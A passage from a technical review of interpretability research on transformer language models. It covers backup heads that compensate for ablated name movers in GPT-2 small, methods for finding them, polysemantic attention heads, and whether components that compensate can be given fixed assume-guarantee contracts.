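|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2 | 0 |
| Off | On | 2 | 0 |
| On | Off | 2 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 2 |

Removing either part alone leaves the score unchanged, although together the two parts supply all of it. The interaction term measures the effect that single removals miss. It is the damage from removing both parts minus the damage from removing each one alone, here 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. If the parts contributed independently, it would be 0.

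Edin and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner. Either shot alone would be fatal, so stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, and testing the soldiers one at a time would clear both of causing the death.

The name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small behave similarly. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, ablating the eight backup heads lowers it by 0.30, and ablating all eleven lowers it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the total damage. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate damages roughly add up to the joint damage.

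### Removing a part and restoring it

Chen and colleagues describe circuits in terms of three kinds of gate. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. There are also two ways to test an input. Researchers can remove it from a working model, or restore it in a model that is running on a corrupted text. For two inputs that together are worth 2, the results are:

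| Gate | Loss from removing one input | Gain from restoring one input | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AND | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues therefore search for circuits using both removal and restoration. They classify a connection as AND if only the removal search finds it, as OR if only the restoration search does, and as ADDER if both do. They checked the labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection changed the output very little, removing one AND connection changed it about as much as removing two, and removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one.

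The labels depend partly on the search, though. Unless the two searches return similar numbers of connections, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group. The share of each gate also varied with the search method. The combined circuits were no more faithful than those found by removal alone, but they varied less between runs, and removing them from the model did more damage.

Real heads often behave like something between these gates. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* applies both tests to every head in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, using sentences with three different names as the corrupted text. Restoring name mover 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.29. It ranks first of 144 heads on the restoration test and twelfth on the removal test. Removing the duplicate token heads matters, but restoring them adds almost nothing,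 because their signal is useful only in combination with what other heads are doing.

The gap between the two tests is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that this gap is small if the corrupted text barely changes either the head's output or the rest of the model's state, or if the later computation is close to linear. When the two texts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the tests ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On the Mary and John task the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

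The same study measures which heads interact with the name movers specifically. Ablating head 10.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the name movers were removed. Head 11.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 without the name movers. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had about the same effect with or without the name movers, even though they are among the four backup heads that most resemble them. Head 9.0 runs too early to respond to the ablation, but the other two could have responded, so a head that can do the same job as the name movers does not necessarily compensate when they are removed.

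Interactions can also reverse the effect of a large group of heads. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is removed, so no single number describes what these heads contribute.

Restoration finds components that duplicate each other, but it can miss a backup head that is dormant in the intact model. It restores the output the head produced in the intact model, so if that output contributed nothing useful, restoring it doesn't help.

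### Estimates from gradients

Ablating every component separately takes at least one run per component, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) study attribution patching, which estimates each effect by multiplying the change that an ablation would make to a component's output by the slope of the model's score with respect to that output. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the effects for every component.

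The estimate can fail badly when later components compensate. Suppose an ablation removes 2 logits directly and later components restore 1.6, so the true loss is 0.4. If the estimate overstates the compensation by 25%, it gives 2 − 2 = 0, and the component drops to the bottom of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem with GradDrop, which repeats the calculation once for each layer, each time blocking the slope through that layer, and averages the absolute values. If all the compensation runs through one layer, blocking that layer leaves the full direct effect of 2. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three important neurons that the plain estimate had missed. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if cancellation had hidden them.

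The compensation that Edin and colleagues found inside attention heads brings the slopes for the attention weights involved close to zero. Their method, GIM, corrects for this by flattening the attention weights while it calculates the slopes, which approximates the effect of changing several weights together. GIM also holds normalisation fixed. On a benchmark for finding circuits in four language models, it scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results on every task. GIM always treats the interacting weights as changing together, which Edin and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong.

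Neither correction helps with a backup head that has an effect only after an earlier head is removed, because it has no effect to estimate in the intact model.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues instead ask which components become more important once a known set is gone. The researcher supplies this primary set, such as the three name movers. The method, conditional co-ablation, then treats each of the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small as follows:

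1. Ablate the head in the intact model and record how the logits of all possible next tokens change.
2. Ablate the primary set and use the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. Ablate the head as well, and record the change from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second. Heads with the largest growth rank highest.

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. A change that shifts every logit equally therefore has size zero.

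The subtraction removes importance that a head already had, so a head whose removal does the same damage in both conditions scores zero, however large the damage. In the OR example, removing part B does 0 damage while part A works and 2 once part A is gone. The increase of 2 equals the interaction term.

Gong and colleagues prove that tests on the intact model can be unable to identify a backup. Their example comes down to a short formula:

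score = q + (1 − q) × b.

Here q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, and b is the backup's output, which is 1 unless the backup is ablated. Another component, n, also has an output of 1 but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model, the score is 1 + 0 × b = 1, so ablating either b or n changes nothing, and the slope of the score is zero for both. After the primary set is removed, the score equals b, so ablating b lowers the score by 1 and ablating n still changes nothing. Any measure based only on a component's own output, slope and single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give b and n the same value.

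A second result describes what makes a head's effect change. With three name movers in the primary set, the head's effect after their removal is exactly the sum of

- its effect in the intact model,
- its three interactions with single name movers,
- its three interactions with pairs of name movers, and
- its one interaction with all three.

This follows from how interactions are defined and assumes nothing about the network. It is useful because testing pairs may not be enough. Suppose any one of three parts can keep a score at 2. Removing any two of them does no damage, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but removing all three lowers the score by 2. A researcher will find this drop by removing two parts and then testing the third. However, the method gives only the sum of the interactions, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

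### How well it finds backups

The Mary and John task provides a test because Wang and colleagues had already identified eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues judged each ranking by how often a randomly chosen backup head came above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5:

| How the heads were ranked | Score |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
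| Size of ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation, pairwise interactions only | 0.927 |
| GradDrop after removal minus GradDrop before | 0.938 |
| Correlation with name mover activity, intact model | 0.93 |

GradDrop was the best of the standard attribution scores on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues compared its values before and after removing the name movers, it did almost as well as conditional co-ablation. Most of conditional co-ablation's improvement over the standard scores therefore comes from comparing the model before and after the removal.

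The last row ranks heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers, which requires no ablation. On this task, a researcher who already knew the name movers could have used this ranking to find the backups nearly as well as by ablating the name movers. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only measures of one component at a time.

A score of 0.941 also makes the top of the list sound better than it is, since only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-ranked heads. Some of the others may not be backups in the relevant sense, since *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found three heads that barely interacted with the name movers.

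Heads other than the eight documented backups also compensate. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding selected heads at their original outputs, which stops those heads from compensating. Holding the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and holding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Holding the top eight from GradDrop on the intact model lowered it by 1.36, although none of them were documented backups. A method can therefore find the documented backups without finding the heads that matter most for compensation.

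Gong and colleagues also used the ranking to repair an incomplete circuit. They applied the completeness criterion to one knockout, comparing how much the logit difference falls in the model and in the circuit when the name movers are removed. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the top eight heads. Adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50. Adding heads ranked only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap to 0.18, but that list contained just one documented backup, so a small gap for one knockout is weak evidence that the added heads are the right ones.

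The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four primary sets on three kinds of prompt each and compared the ranking with the loss from holding each head at its original output. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads.

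They also ablated induction heads in eight other models, together with ten heads chosen by the method. In every model, this did more damage than ablating the induction heads with ten random heads, but using the heads GradDrop chose did slightly more damage on average. The test includes damage from removing heads that already mattered in the intact model, so it provides little evidence about backups specifically.

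The researcher also has to know at least part of the primary set. Starting from just one of the three name movers gave a score of 0.94. Starting from the circuit's induction heads gave 0.36, worse than guessing, and adding four unrelated heads to the right set lowered the score to 0.74. This is a serious limitation, because compensation hides the primary components too. Wang and colleagues could find the name movers because these heads write directly to the answer, but that approach may not work for a component that acts through several later ones.

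### Dormant heads and fixed couplings

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that an ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation as a fixed coupling that is already present before the ablation. Both descriptions can be true of the same component, even though they seem incompatible.

In the dose law, a component contributes own + γ × dose, where the dose is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the earlier signal is neutral. Take a component with own = 1 and γ = −1:

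| Dose | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| ½ | 1 − ½ = ½ |
| 0 (signal neutralised) | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The backup contributes nothing in the intact model, so it is dormant in Gong and colleagues' sense, but it follows the same line throughout. In their formula with b = 1, it contributes 1 − q, which is the dose law with own = 1, γ = −1 and dose q.

The remaining disagreement is whether the contribution changes gradually between the two endpoints or jumps. Gong and colleagues tested this by scaling down the name movers' outputs in steps. The average loss from ablating a backup head rose from 0.047 logits in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 as they removed 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the name movers' output. The increase was almost exactly linear, and random heads showed no such increase.

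The doses used by Ahmad and colleagues may not have weakened any "task complete" signal. Scaling down the whole output weakens any such signal too, and the backups still responded gradually. Like the dose measurements, these figures are averages, so they don't rule out sudden switches at different thresholds. The backup heads also weren't fully dormant before the scaling, when they contributed 0.57 logits between them.

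A backup that responds linearly as the primary component weakens is easier to find, because weakening the primary slightly is enough to reveal it. If the backup responds only past a threshold, a researcher has to remove most of the signal whose loss triggers it before its behavior changes.

### The number of possible removals

Conditional co-ablation takes little compute for one primary set. On GPT-2 small, it requires 283 ablated runs per prompt, and 16 prompts were enough for a score of 0.93. But the result applies only to that set, and there are too many possible sets to test them all. The model's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about nine quadrillion sets of eleven (the number of name movers and backups combined). Counting sets of every size gives 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and each additional head doubles the number of sets.

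The problem is much worse for smaller components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model processing a 1,024-token prompt. Even testing these one at a time would take an enormous amount of compute.

Random sampling can still miss these components. Kramár and colleagues ablate random subsets of components and compare the average damage from subsets that contain a given component with the damage from those that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any single component that a search has missed. However, the method assumes that effects roughly add up, and they don't when one component compensates for the loss of another. If each head has a 10% chance of being in a subset, only about one subset in a thousand will contain all three name movers, so a backup that matters only without them will hardly affect the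 averages.

Researchers can therefore test only the removals they have some reason to try. They can show that a particular head takes over when the name movers are removed, but ablation experiments alone cannot rule out other backups that matter only after some other combination of heads is removed.

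## Attention heads that do different jobs in different texts

Self-repair appears when researchers damage a model, but an attention head's role can also change from one text to another in an intact model. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it does unrelated jobs in different texts.

A head that does different jobs in different texts still computes the same function, because its weights stay the same. A complete description of that function would cover every job, but researchers usually describe a head after studying it on one task, and the description may be wrong for other texts.

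### Heads with more than one job

An early example is head 1.4 of a transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs. In 2023, researchers studied the model completing Python documentation and found that, within a single prompt, this head attended to the last few tokens at some positions and acted as an induction head at others, attending to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

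They then recorded the head's attention on 5,000 prompts of web text and code. This gave about 5 million rows, each showing how the head divided its attention at one position. They classed a row as a behaviour only if that behaviour made up at least 95% of the attention. The most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens, followed by inactivity, in which the head attends only to the markers at the start and end of a text. Many rows fitted no category. In a lot of these, the head seemed to attend from the start of one line of code to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

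To test whether the model uses these behaviours, the researchers wrote prompts that called for each one and made the head inactive at the position where it mattered:

| Behaviour | Correct predictions, intact model | Correct predictions, head inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 100% | 80% |

Turning off the head at other positions had little effect. The researchers designed the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so the table doesn't show how much the head matters in ordinary code.

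Larger models have such heads too. *Successor Heads* describes head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". The researchers took 128 passages of ordinary text, replaced the head's direct contribution with an average, and examined the cases where this head supported the correct token more than any other head did. Succession was the most common behaviour, but the head also helped to complete acronyms, such as by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD". In other cases the correct token came later in a sequence but was not the next item, such as "third" after "first".

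The head sometimes appears to copy earlier words as well, but copying was negligible among these cases. The researchers sorted the cases using only the correct token and the tokens the head attended to most, so some matches may be coincidences. Succession accounted for 38% of the head's total reduction in the model's loss, but 29% came from cases that fitted none of the categories, so the list of jobs is incomplete.

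Head 10.2 in GPT-2 small is one of the backup heads from the Mary and John task. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that it also repeats digits from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and helps to predict the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web links. They ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time on texts they wrote to test each of these two jobs, and ablating 10.2 did the most damage on both. Copying digits could be the same job as copying names, but producing a new string of characters is not copying.

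Kissane and colleagues also explained an unusual use of induction heads on the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads write a signal about the position of the first "John", but did not determine what the signal contained. Kissane and colleagues found that it indicates whether the repeated name came before or after "and", as in "John and Mary" or "Mary and John".

To test this, Kissane and colleagues took the two attention layers containing the induction heads and replaced their outputs at the second "John" with outputs from other sentences. In one experiment, the other sentences had different names and extra words in two places, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured relative to zero ablation. In another, the only change was that "alongside" replaced "and", and the model kept 43%.

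The induction heads may have the same function here as in other texts and differ only in their role. An induction head attends to the word after the first "John", which is "and" in "John and Mary went" but "went" in "Mary and John went". If the head writes information about that word as it normally does, later heads could use that information to work out the order of the names.

The clearest recent case comes from Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, which presents a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across a wide range of text. Earlier research at Anthropic had identified an early head in the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to measure the width of a line. Luger and colleagues found that it does three things:

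- From a newline, it attends to the previous newline, which is the behaviour already known.
- From the second part of a long word, it attends to the first part, such as from "ability" to "interpret".
- In a year, which the model splits into two tokens, it attends from the second token to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776.

These behaviours cover most of the examples they examined. They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three.

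Even a correct list of jobs can omit important conditions. The examples suggested that the head responds to all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, so a specification written from the examples would have been wrong for 1987 to 1999.

### How common polysemantic heads are

Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two tasks. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and is ideally active in only one recognisable kind of context.

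They trained one autoencoder per layer, on the outputs of all its heads joined end to end. Each feature therefore has one slice for each head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes:

share of head k = length of slice k / sum of the lengths of all slices.

If a layer had two heads and a feature's slices had lengths 3 and 1, the first head's share would be 75%. For each of the 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features in which it had the highest share. The ten features were all closely related for only 14 heads, about 10% of the total.

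The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ten features may be too few to reveal a head's less prominent jobs, so some of the 14 heads could be polysemantic too. But the features of some heads may share an abstract pattern that the researchers missed, and an autoencoder can learn misleading features. The classification also depends on judgement. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text, and the researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but it could also be a single general "context" head.

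Kissane and colleagues therefore treat unrelated features in a head as evidence, but not proof, that it does several jobs. The digit and web link experiments on head 10.2 confirmed one case without using autoencoders, but the results were less clear when the researchers looked in ordinary text for the suspected behaviours of some other heads.

The picture is even more mixed in a larger model, Mistral-7B. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 of its heads attend while the model reads passages from novels. Oskin left out attention to "sink" tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, which heads attend to when their output would not be useful. Twelve categories covered most of the remaining attention, including the previous token, tokens two to eight places back, and earlier occurrences of the current token.

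Almost every head divided its attention among several categories. For the median head, the largest category received only 23% of the remaining attention. However, many of the categories differ only in distance, so a head that gathers information from the last 60 tokens would appear in several of them while doing one job. When Oskin merged the twelve categories into four families, 191 heads attended almost entirely to nearby tokens. The other 833 still attended to more than one family, but where a head attends doesn't show what it copies, so 833 isn't a count of polysemantic heads.

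Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured something different, namely how well one can predict a head's output without knowing the particular text. For each pair of common tokens, they calculated how much attention the head pays on average from one to the other, and what it copies on average. They used these averages to predict the head's output from the set of tokens in a text, ignoring their order. Then they ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how far their outputs departed from the prediction:

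| Least predictable from the tokens alone | Most predictable from the tokens alone |
|---|---|
| Heads that move information about position | Duplicate token heads |
| Induction heads | Previous token heads |
| Name mover heads | |

A head can be predictable and still behave differently in different texts. Adler and colleagues averaged each head's output over many texts before comparing it with the prediction. For a previous token head, the prediction doesn't account for which token came last, so it is poor on any single text, but the errors average out.

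Being sensitive to context is also different from having several jobs. Induction head 5.5 is among the 20 least predictable heads because the word it attends to depends on the earlier text, even if the head follows the same rule every time. Head 10.2, which has two apparently unrelated jobs, is not among the 20.

Adler and colleagues suggest that the two ends of the ranking correspond to two stages of a computation. In the first stage, a head applies the same rule at every position, such as recording the previous token. In the second, another head uses these records in a way that depends on the text. For example, previous token heads supply records to induction heads, and duplicate token heads supply them to name movers. If the pattern holds beyond these two circuits, heads in the first stage should be easier to specify than heads in the second.

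### Several jobs or one general function

A head can also appear to have several jobs because researchers have studied it on several narrow tasks. For example, copy suppression is a single function that explains several apparent roles of head 10.7. Head 9.9 may be a similar case. Adler and colleagues list it as both a "name mover" and a "letter mover", labels from separate studies, and it also behaves partly like an induction head on repeated random tokens. All three roles could be described as copying the token the head attends to.

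The successor head provides stronger evidence that different tasks can share a mechanism. It handles numbers, months, days and letters, which could be four separate jobs. *Successor Heads* tests whether they share a mechanism by splitting the vector for a word like "February" into two parts, one for its place in the sequence and one for the type of sequence. If place is represented the same way in all sequences, the place part of one word should be combinable with the sequence part of another.

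This worked even for Roman numerals, which the researchers had not used to find the two parts. Combining the place of "III" with the sequence of "January" gave "March". The method failed only for I, V and X, which are also single letters. When the researchers edited the head's input for "fifth", replacing a feature for 5 with one for 7, the head's output favoured "eighth". Such edits did not work for days or letters, so the shared mechanism may not cover everything the head can increment.

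The same analysis suggests that "greater-than" is not a separate job. The head's weights favour items that come after the successor over items that come before it, so the head may support "third" after "first" because it raises the scores of later items in general. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, since the last letter of "OSD" does not come after "Defense" in any sequence.

Luger and colleagues examined a more difficult case, a middle-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had studied on multiple-choice questions. On these questions, the head finds the correct answer and copies its label. However, none of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues then analysed a wider range of text, including sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. In each example, the head attended to something the model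 had marked as relevant and copied it.

But the features involved differed completely between contexts. The feature for a multiple-choice answer was never active at the same time as the feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one general function or many separate ones that follow the same template.

One way to find out is to check whether the head itself distinguishes between the contexts. Suppose one feature, a, marks the correct answer to a question, and another, b, marks the sentiment of a review. They point in different directions in the residual stream, so other components can tell them apart. A head's key matrix could treat them in two ways:

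- If it computes a + b, either feature alone gives a key of 1. The head cannot tell them apart, so it responds to both in the same way.
- If it computes the pair (a, b), the first feature gives (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1). The head can match each with a different query, as it would need to for two separate jobs.

The answer selection head is more like the first case. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The nearby features marked relevant content in many contexts, although they were almost perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. By contrast, for the years behaviour of the line width head, the nearby features were all about years.

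Their best guess is that the answer selection head has one function, but they are not fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples, and the description "copies whatever is relevant" is too vague to test because it fits almost any text in which a head copies something useful.

A precise description of a head can also be incomplete. Luger and colleagues found a third head that seemed to attend from a country to places that do not belong to it. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights showed the same pattern. Yet many ordinary texts that activated the head did not clearly fit this description, and some had nothing to do with places.

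Heads that share a label can also follow different rules. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and that label is not precise enough to predict when either will act. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 needs only one matching token before it attends to the token that followed the match, while head 5.1 mostly needs at least two. In ordinary texts with longer matches, they replaced one of the matching tokens so that only one match remained. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

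To decide whether a head has one job or several, researchers need to describe what it does precisely enough that the description could be proven wrong, then test it on the full range of texts where the head is active. If the cases that don't fit the description form groups that the head's weights keep separate, the head probably has several jobs.

Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test but have not yet run it. They would split the line width head into three heads, each with one behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Success would not be conclusive by itself, because one could also split a copying head into one head for names and another for digits. The split would also have to follow distinctions that the original head makes.

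### Features instead of heads

If one head does several jobs, it may be better to specify each job separately. This is easier for heads than for neurons. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later components need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. Luger and colleagues point out that because a head can write in many directions, it can use a different one for each job, and later components can identify the job from that head's output alone.

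The features that Kissane and colleagues found could be the units for such specifications. In a two-layer model, one feature indicates that "board" comes next because it followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. They compared the feature with this rule on a million tokens. When the feature was strongly active, the rule nearly always applied. The feature was inactive in 68 places where the rule applied, but in all of them it was clear from the text that "board" was not the right continuation. The claim that this feature follows the rule is much narrower and easier to check than the claim that a head performs induction.

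Features also reveal regularities that are hard to see in the words. In one text, the head that favours places that do not belong attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted most other African countries, it stayed well above 0.08.

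However, the features leave out part of what the layers compute. Kissane and colleagues replaced each attention layer's output in GPT-2 small with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, one layer at a time. This recovered between 76% and 99% of the performance that the model loses when the layer's output is set to zero. They could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled. The features also describe only what a head writes, not why it attends where it does. A specification built from them would have to limit the effect of everything they miss.

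Features can also split up a single job. Current methods give each feature one output direction, but copying requires a different direction for every word. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features like the one for "board". Luger and colleagues argue that behaviours such as copying and succession may make more sense as single units with many output directions.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, look for units in the head's weights instead. They use singular vectors, which break a matrix down into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength. A head can pass information between two words only if the words together match a pair of directions in its QK matrix and the word supplying the information also matches an input direction in its OV matrix. Cho and colleagues interpret these directions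 as features and use them to place heads in a continuous space, where heads with similar operations are close together, so no head needs a single label. The directions stay the same from text to text, but they may not correspond to a head's actual jobs, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* also bears on the choice of unit.

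This 2026 study found heads in four language models that help across different word relations, languages and linguistic phenomena. It calls them "general-purpose" heads and suggests that their outputs share a component useful for several tasks. If so, that component might be a better unit than the whole head or one feature per task.

Even with the right units, some context-dependence remains, because a unit's effect depends on how later components respond to it. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that state whether each of three links is present: A to B, B to C, and A to C. They kept these facts the same and varied the instruction, asking either whether there is a path from A through B to C or whether A links directly to C.

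Researchers shifted one head's output slightly up and down and measured the response in later heads. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest of five models, changing the instruction more than doubled the first head's influence on the third and moved its influence on the second from clearly negative to slightly positive. In the other four models, the pattern of influence among the selected components also changed with the instruction.

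In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett then kept the written instruction, which asked about the first link, and edited the residual stream in an early layer. They added the average difference between its activations when the prompt asks about the second link and when it asks about the first. The same later heads now responded more to the second link. "Reads the link from A to B" would therefore be a poor description of such a head. "Reads whichever link the task signal selects" might hold under both instructions, but it makes the task signal part of the head's input.

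A description of how one head affects another may need to include the same condition. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett built two linear maps from an earlier head's output to a later head's response, one without the edit and one with it. They used the maps to predict the effect of changing a fact. In Gemma, the map for the current condition had a squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two maps did. In Qwen, the error was only 5.0% lower, so a single map for both conditions would have been almost as accurate.

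## Whether a component that responds to others can have a fixed contract

Self-repair and changing roles make it tempting to conclude that nobody could write a fixed specification for a component. None of the researchers discussed so far sets out this argument in full, but a natural reconstruction is:

1. A contract for a component must hold whatever the other components do.
2. What a component contributes to the answer depends on what the other components do.
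3. Therefore, no component can have a fixed contract.

### Function and role

The first premise is too strong, because a contract has to hold only in surroundings that satisfy its assumptions. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) calls these the contract's valid environments.

The bigger problem is that a contract describes a component's function, while the second premise is about its role, which can change from run to run. For example, a heater with a thermostat gives off a lot of heat when the stove in the same room is cold and none when the stove is hot, so its contribution depends on the stove. But the rule "heat whenever the room is below 19 degrees" never changes. An engineer can write the rule without mentioning the stove, because the stove affects the heater only through the room's temperature.

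An attention head follows a fixed rule once training is over. Ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small changes the input to backup head 10.10, but not the rule it applies to that input.

Every component has at least one true contract. For an attention head, this could be the exact formula for the head's output, weights included, with no restriction on the input. This contract would hold for every text and after any ablation of other components, but it would be useless because it is as long and as hard to understand as the head itself. The contract "the output is some vector" is short and true, but equally useless.

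Self-repair and changing roles don't settle in advance whether a component has a contract that is short enough to reason with and strong enough to prove something worthwhile. Lee and colleagues similarly treat whether a classifier can be split into smaller models as a property that a trained network may or may not have. To pass their test, the smaller models must differ from one another and together agree with the original near its decision boundaries, where a small change to the input would change the predicted class. Language transformers mostly passed, while vision models often failed. However, the smaller models are separate models for different classes, so the result doesn't show that attention heads have short contracts.

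### An example with two heads

Here is an invented example of a short contract for a head that compensates. Head 1 adds x to the logit of the right answer, where x depends on the text and lies between 0 and 3. Head 2 runs later, reads x from the residual stream and adds

b = 0.7 × (3 − x).

It makes up for 70% of any shortfall in head 1, about the share that later layers restored in the middle of Chinchilla.

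| Head 1 adds (x) | Head 2 adds (b) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Suppose the model gives the right answer whenever the two heads together add at least 2 logits, and someone wants to prove that they always do. Giving each head's contribution its own fixed range isn't enough. Head 1 adds between 0 and 3 logits, and head 2 adds between 0 and 2.1. Both ranges are correct, but they allow both heads to add 0 at the same time, so together they guarantee only a sum between 0 and 5.1. The proof fails even though the actual sum never falls below 2.1.

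A better contract for head 2 relates its output to its input: "if x is between 0 and 3, then b = 0.7 × (3 − x)". The sum is then

x + 0.7 × (3 − x) = 2.1 + 0.3x,

which lies between 2.1 and 3, so the proof succeeds. It also covers zero ablation of head 1, because x = 0 satisfies the assumption. The contract therefore proves that the model still gives the right answer without head 1, and nobody has to run the ablation to find out.

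This contract is fixed even though head 2's contribution varies. The proof depends on head 2's compensation, because the sum could be as low as 0 if head 2 never responded to head 1.

*Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2020), which is about designing systems such as drones, makes the distinction in general terms. It treats a contract as any set of allowed input-output pairs. An "independent" contract is the special case that gives one range for the inputs and another for the outputs, with no connection between them. "The output is greater than the input" cannot be written this way, and neither can most contracts. A component with four possible inputs and four possible outputs has 65,536 possible contracts, of which at most 256 are independent. Contracts that specify a fixed contribution fail in the two-head example, but self-repair gives no reason to reject the other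 kinds.

The formula doesn't have to be exact either. If head 2's output could be off by up to 0.1, the sum would still be at least 2.0, which is just enough. If it could be off by up to 0.3, the guaranteed minimum would be 1.8 and the proof would fail.

Ahmad and colleagues found that a counterweight's contribution falls roughly in a straight line as the earlier signal grows. This dose law has the same shape as head 2's contract, but it isn't a contract yet, because it describes averages over hundreds of statements and a contract must set limits that hold for every input its assumption allows. The law also describes a neuron's effect on the final score, including its effects through later components, whereas a contract for the neuron would have to describe the neuron's own output.

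### Inputs that no text produces

The two-head proof requires head 2 to follow its formula for every x from 0 to 3. Researchers usually check such claims on ordinary text, which may not cover the whole range. If x is above 2 on every text they try, a head that follows the formula above 2 but adds nothing when x is lower would pass every test. But ablating head 1 would reduce the sum to 0 instead of 2.1.

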